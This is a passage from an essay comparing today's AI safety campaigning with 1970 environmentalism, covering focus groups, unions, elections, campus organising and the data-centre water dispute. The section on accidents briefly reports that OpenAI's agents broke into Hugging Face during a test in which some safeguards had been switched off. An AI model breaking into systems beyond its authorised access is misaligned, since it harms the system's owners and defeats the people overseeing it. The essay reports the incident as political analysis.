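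Some critics of the AI safety movement fear that talk of extinction makes people care less about harms that are already happening. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The 10,800 participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Participants were much more worried about present harms than about extinction.

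Richard Hatcher and Whitney Young had no evidence of this kind when they warned that pollution would distract the country from poverty. But they were worried about governments as well as individuals, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people describe AI, points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding and regulators' attention. Many AI safety campaigners fear the opposite, that jobs and schools will crowd out extinction risk when Congress writes a law, and a survey of people reading headlines can't show whether that will happen.

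The nuclear test ban reduced radioactive fallout in milk but did not end the arms race, which gives AI safety campaigners some reason for concern. A campaign about AI and jobs could likewise win retraining or severance pay while companies went on building more capable systems.

Campaigners could also talk about everyday life without talking about wages. McKibben (2026), in *We Need a Human Environmentalism to Fight AI's Assault on Meaning*, warns that AI threatens to make people irrelevant by intruding on the activities that give them meaning. Galbraith made a similar complaint, that a rich country could lack things no shop sold. There is a little evidence that McKibben's argument appeals to people. In focus groups described in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the claim that AI is dehumanising did much better than the claim that it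 makes people dumber, because users did not think it had made *them* dumber. It is less clear what law would protect the activities that give people meaning.

### Scientists, towns and campuses

The St. Louis scientists mostly worked for universities and hospitals, and didn't need permission from bomb makers to test teeth. Many AI safety experts, however, work for the companies that build the AI systems. Daniel Filan, a researcher quoted in Transformer, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong.

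Experts inside AI companies know things that outsiders don't, and their warnings can sound like confessions. But not everyone trusts them. Engagious first tried to persuade its focus groups by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not.

Campaigners also lack an equivalent of the St. Louis baby tooth survey, in which families contributed to the research and learned something about their own city. The nearest current effort is probably the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme that trains online video makers to explain AI risk. Its co-founder, Akshyae Singh, told Transformer that he could explain the danger to his parents. He may well be right, but viewers only receive an explanation. An independent group could go further by, for example, testing the chatbots that local children use. It could do much less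 with the most powerful models, because the companies decide who can examine them before release.

Earth Day's national office could let each town choose its own subject because most of the choices, such as a cleaner river in Albion or cleaner air in Denver, helped the environment. Local victories over AI contribute less reliably to safety. If a town turns away a data centre, the developer may build it in the next county, and a school that bans chatbots has no effect on the models a company trains.

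PauseAI US wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. Felix de Simone, one of its organisers, says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that the group welcomes people with any worry about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, says in the same article that climate groups can use very different tactics because they all want to slow and reverse warming. She wonders whether AI groups could ever agree on a goal like that. If they could, letting people join for any reason but asking them all to support one demand would suit AI campaigners better than Nelson's invitation to mark Earth Day in any way people wanted, though it would attract fewer people.

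A loose movement also can't choose who associates with it. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. According to Transformer, the man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's online forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people a better alternative to attempted murder. That is plausible in general, though this suspect had already found an organisation.

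Campuses still offer time, halls and experts. Students also have a grievance. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in five countries in which 60 percent of students feared they would struggle to find work in a world with AI. But today's students have much less practice at protest than those of 1970, who had been holding teach-ins about Vietnam for five years. The organisers of the October walkout also had less than eight weeks between their launch and the event.

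ENACT never found out whether its teach-in had changed anyone's mind, but campus organisers could now survey audiences before and after an event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes such a survey at a public book talk at Harvard that March, in which audience members said how great they thought the risk was and how much priority it deserved. These surveys can't show how long a change lasts, and people who go to a talk about AI risk are not typical, but organisers would learn more from one than from a head count.

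### Unions and accidents

The auto workers backed clean-air rules that did not threaten their jobs. Unions whose members AI might replace have a more direct interest in rules on AI. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* points to the Hollywood writers and actors who went on strike in 2023, partly to get safeguards against AI-generated scripts and digital replicas of actors. A union can also turn the private worry about retraining that the focus groups revealed into a shared demand.

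Unions' demands are likely to concern how employers use AI, not what companies develop. Truthout's *The Fight Against Big Tech’s AI Takeover Must Continue Past the Midterms* describes a bargain that Walter Reuther and other labour leaders struck with management, in which workers played down control over new technology in return for regular raises and pensions. A union offered a similar deal over AI might reasonably take it. Building workers have a reason to oppose a freeze outright, because data centres give them work, as nuclear plants did in the 1970s. Unions could still help a wider campaign with money and mailing lists, as the auto workers did when they printed attacks on the car.

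AI had something like an oil spill in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The company responsible was known, but there were no images comparable to photographs of oil-covered birds. Engagious held two rounds of focus groups, in late July and August, where conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI risk. Most participants had not heard of the break-in.

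Many were horrified when they did. In the first round, conservatives had found catastrophic risk implausible. For the second, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the break-in, and reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect". The evidence is weak, because Engagious gives no sample size and did not assign people to the two scripts at random. It also changed other parts of the script, adding an acknowledgment that the danger sounded like a Hollywood film. But if the finding holds up, an accident that gets little notice at first can become useful once somebody tells the story well, as with the old photograph of the burning Cuyahoga.

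Waging Nonviolence agrees that shocking events mostly amplify movements that already exist, but one of its own examples shows how easy it is to give such events too much credit. It says activists used the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, whom a facial recognition system had misidentified in Detroit, to force cities like San Francisco to ban the technology. But San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, before police arrested Williams in January 2020.

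*Notes from the other existential risk* says the reaction to the Hugging Face break-in followed a pattern familiar from climate disasters. People were shocked, others pointed out that the developers had deliberately switched off some safeguards for a test, and then the news moved on. Get Oil Out had a petition ready within days of the Santa Barbara oil spill, whereas Irreplaceable did not exist until six weeks after the break-in.

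### Elections and the two parties

A fight over a data centre could give a new Dirty Dozen campaign the local grievance it would need. But AI's critics sometimes back opposing candidates, whereas the environmentalists of 1970 had a single list. Understanding AI reports that in a North Carolina primary in March 2026, Bernie Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, while a super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections) led by the AI safety advocate Brad Carson supported Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won. The industry has super PACs too, and Transformer reports that one pro-AI network of them, Leading the Future, had raised more than $75 million and claimed $140 million.

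Democrats will lead Congress from January 2027, and according to Africanews' *US* (2026), they are likely to examine Anthropic more closely. It is not clear that AI decided any of the 2026 races. In the 2025 survey that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment, whereas pollution was near the top of Gallup's list in April 1970.

AI has critics in both parties. Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican senator, and Mark Warner, a moderate Democrat, proposed a law to track job losses from AI. In 2025, after Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn opposed a ban on state AI laws, 99 senators voted to remove it. But Trump does not seem to fear the voters who want a slowdown, whereas Nixon was afraid of losing votes to Muskie.

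In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Jeffrey Heninger draws lessons for other movements from his study of how environmentalism lost bipartisan support. He mainly advises making allies among politicians, staff and think tanks on both sides, and continuing to try after one side starts to withdraw its support. He thinks environmentalists relied too much on Al Gore and other Democrats when they could still have found rising Republicans willing to help. They also lost badly over flawed proposals, including a 1993 energy tax with exemptions for favoured industries, and such defeats give opponents something to rally against.

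Heninger also warns against mission creep, in which a group gradually adopts its allies' other goals. More people agree about the environment alone than about all of the environment, abortion and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The mixed demands at the Nasdaq protest in November showed that AI campaigners are already running this risk. That month Food & Water Watch, a partner in the October walkout, was asking for donations with the words "The Blue Wave opened Congress' doors", which will not help campaigners recruit Republicans.

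Heninger acknowledges that he draws on one movement and that much of the advice is his own opinion. He blames fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks more than environmentalists. Earth Day doesn't fit his warning about mission creep very well either, since people used it to talk about the war, housing and population, and Republicans still took part. The parties were less divided in 1970, so a movement could take up more causes without seeming partisan. AI Impacts also advises casting as wide a net as possible. A group can do this without mission creep by recruiting all sorts of people and asking them to agree on very little.

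### Should the movement grow at all?

Advocates of a mass movement argue that experts have not won enough on their own. Transformer credits the inside strategy with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and parts of the European Union's AI Act, but Trump rescinded the order, and the EU was preparing to weaken and delay the act. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI, and that whichever organised groups turn up will shape how it does so. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, worries most about extinction but thinks campaigners must take "side roads" to that issue through jobs, children and data centres.

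McCoy goes further and traces those complaints to one cause, a few executives who answer to nobody. This argument is more convincing about power than about loss of control, because a government laboratory that answered to voters could also lose control of an AI system it did not understand.

In 2023 the writer Erik Hoel directly compared AI safety with the environmentalism of 1970. Transformer quotes him as saying that "the correct move was activism" then, rather than finding a foolproof plan for climate change, and that what works is "panic, lobbying, and outrage". Earth Day's organisers indeed had no plan. But climate change was a minor subject in 1970, and half a century of activism has not solved it. Activists had more success with smog, after Muskie's subcommittee, working behind closed doors, turned public concern into a detailed law.

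Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, makes the fullest case against building a movement. He argues that a movement needs a demand that stays the same, while useful AI policy changes with the technology. If campaigners had built a movement around a pause at the level of GPT-4, its demand would already be unworkable. Movements also need to know whether they are making progress. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can keep to their goal as they move from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. Leicht therefore expects easier and more popular grievances to take over the movement. Politicians could then pass a law that satisfies the public's demand for AI regulation but does nothing about loss of control.

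Leicht also thinks that paid organising could discredit existing support. In his view, the 99 senators took opposition to the ban on state laws seriously because they believed it was genuine. A critic has since called Irreplaceable astroturf, which fits Leicht's concern. He would prefer separate groups with narrow causes, such as artists worried about copyright, because they would be harder to divert and their mistakes would not embarrass AI safety experts.

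The Clean Air Act partly answers Leicht's point about changing demands, because it let industry choose the equipment and voters did not need to understand the chemistry. An equivalent law might forbid systems more capable than people until there was strong evidence that people could control them, which is close to what Humans in Control wants from an international agreement. But officials can measure carbon monoxide with an instrument, while there is no agreed test of whether people control an AI system. Leicht is more convincing when he says that a movement could not tell whether it was winning.

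### The data-centre water complaint

A broad coalition might have to accept concerns that some of its members doubt, such as the water that data centres use. Understanding AI considers this worry exaggerated, but cites an analysis by the news site Heatmap which found that water was the reason press reports most often gave for local opposition to data centres. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that water was one subject the two sides had trouble agreeing on. He feared that passionate people with a poor understanding of AI would overwhelm an alliance.

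An AI safety group that joined a fight like the one in Howell Township would have to decide whether to repeat this complaint or correct it. Repeating it would make friends, but the developer could rebut it with figures at the next hearing. That would damage the group's reputation for expertise, which Leicht considers one of the field's two main assets. AI Impacts also advises against repeating it, because being caught in a dishonest claim loses more trust than making a clumsy honest one. If the group publicly corrected its neighbours, it might be left without allies even if it was right.

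The group could instead support the better-founded complaints. Data centres use a lot of electricity, and other customers sometimes pay part of the cost of upgrading the grid. Truthout mentions reports of secret deals between technology companies and local governments, which residents can object to however much water the data centres use. A large user could also strain a dry district's water supply even if the national total is small, so the group would need to check the local figures before telling anyone they are wrong.

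Leicht is right that a popular demand can be quite different from a useful one. If the residents win on water, the company could install cooling that reuses its water, get its permit and train the models it had planned. If the township refused the data centre altogether, the company could look for another site. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national ban on building data centres until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law. That would do more to slow development in the United States, but whether it did anything lasting about loss of control would depend on what was in the law.

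But allies can also change their minds. By November 2026 Food & Water Watch had gone beyond water and published *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI* (Schlosberg and Jones, 2026), which calls the advance of AI a threat to the economy and democracy as well as the planet. One article is not much evidence, but it runs against Leicht's argument, which suggests that AI safety groups would take up water instead. The conservation clubs are a better counterexample, because they took up pollution after 1970 without giving up wilderness, and ten years later they helped win the Alaska lands act.

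People may also support a policy without sharing the fear behind it. In Engagious' first round, participants supported six measures, including government tests of AI systems, compulsory reports of incidents and a "kill switch" for a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. They had just heard a script in favour of those measures, so opponents would probably find it easier to persuade voters who had not heard it. But all six measures were specific, and conservatives liked them better than the general idea of more regulation. An alliance that begins with jobs or electricity bills could ask for measures like these alongside its own demands. If safety campaigners let their allies write the list of demands, they have little reason to expect it to include any of these measures.

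### What was easier in 1970

People called the conservation clubs elitist, but none of the clubs had a famous supporter in prison, as effective altruism did when Sam Bankman-Fried was jailed after the collapse of his crypto exchange, FTX. Leicht says the affair did AI safety real damage, even though it got little attention compared with what protests seek. Transformer quotes a former Biden official as saying that people on the left in Washington think effective altruists are "the devil". A union or parents' group that accepts help from AI safety donors may therefore have to defend its ties to them, which is easier if it named them at the start.

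One country could also largely clean up its air alone, whereas AI companies compete across borders. In November 2026 about 150 people outside OpenAI's office called for a treaty between the United States and China before Trump met Xi Jinping, according to enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*. One of them, a former software engineer, said that if the United States alone slowed down, China would take the lead. Some of the conservative men in Engagious' groups had the same worry, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. American voters can press their own government to negotiate one, but they have no vote in China.

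AI's supporters can promise more than the defenders of fossil fuels could. *Notes from the other existential risk* remarks that nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. But AI safety campaigners have an advantage, according to the same essay, because they need to restrain only a handful of companies, while billions of people burn fuel.

Environmentalists also had more time than AI safety campaigners may have. More than eight years passed between the first excerpts from *Silent Spring* and the Clean Air Act, and the women campaigning against fallout, smog and sewage had started even earlier. Irreplaceable calls for binding rules on AI to be in force by January 2030, less than three and a half years after its launch.
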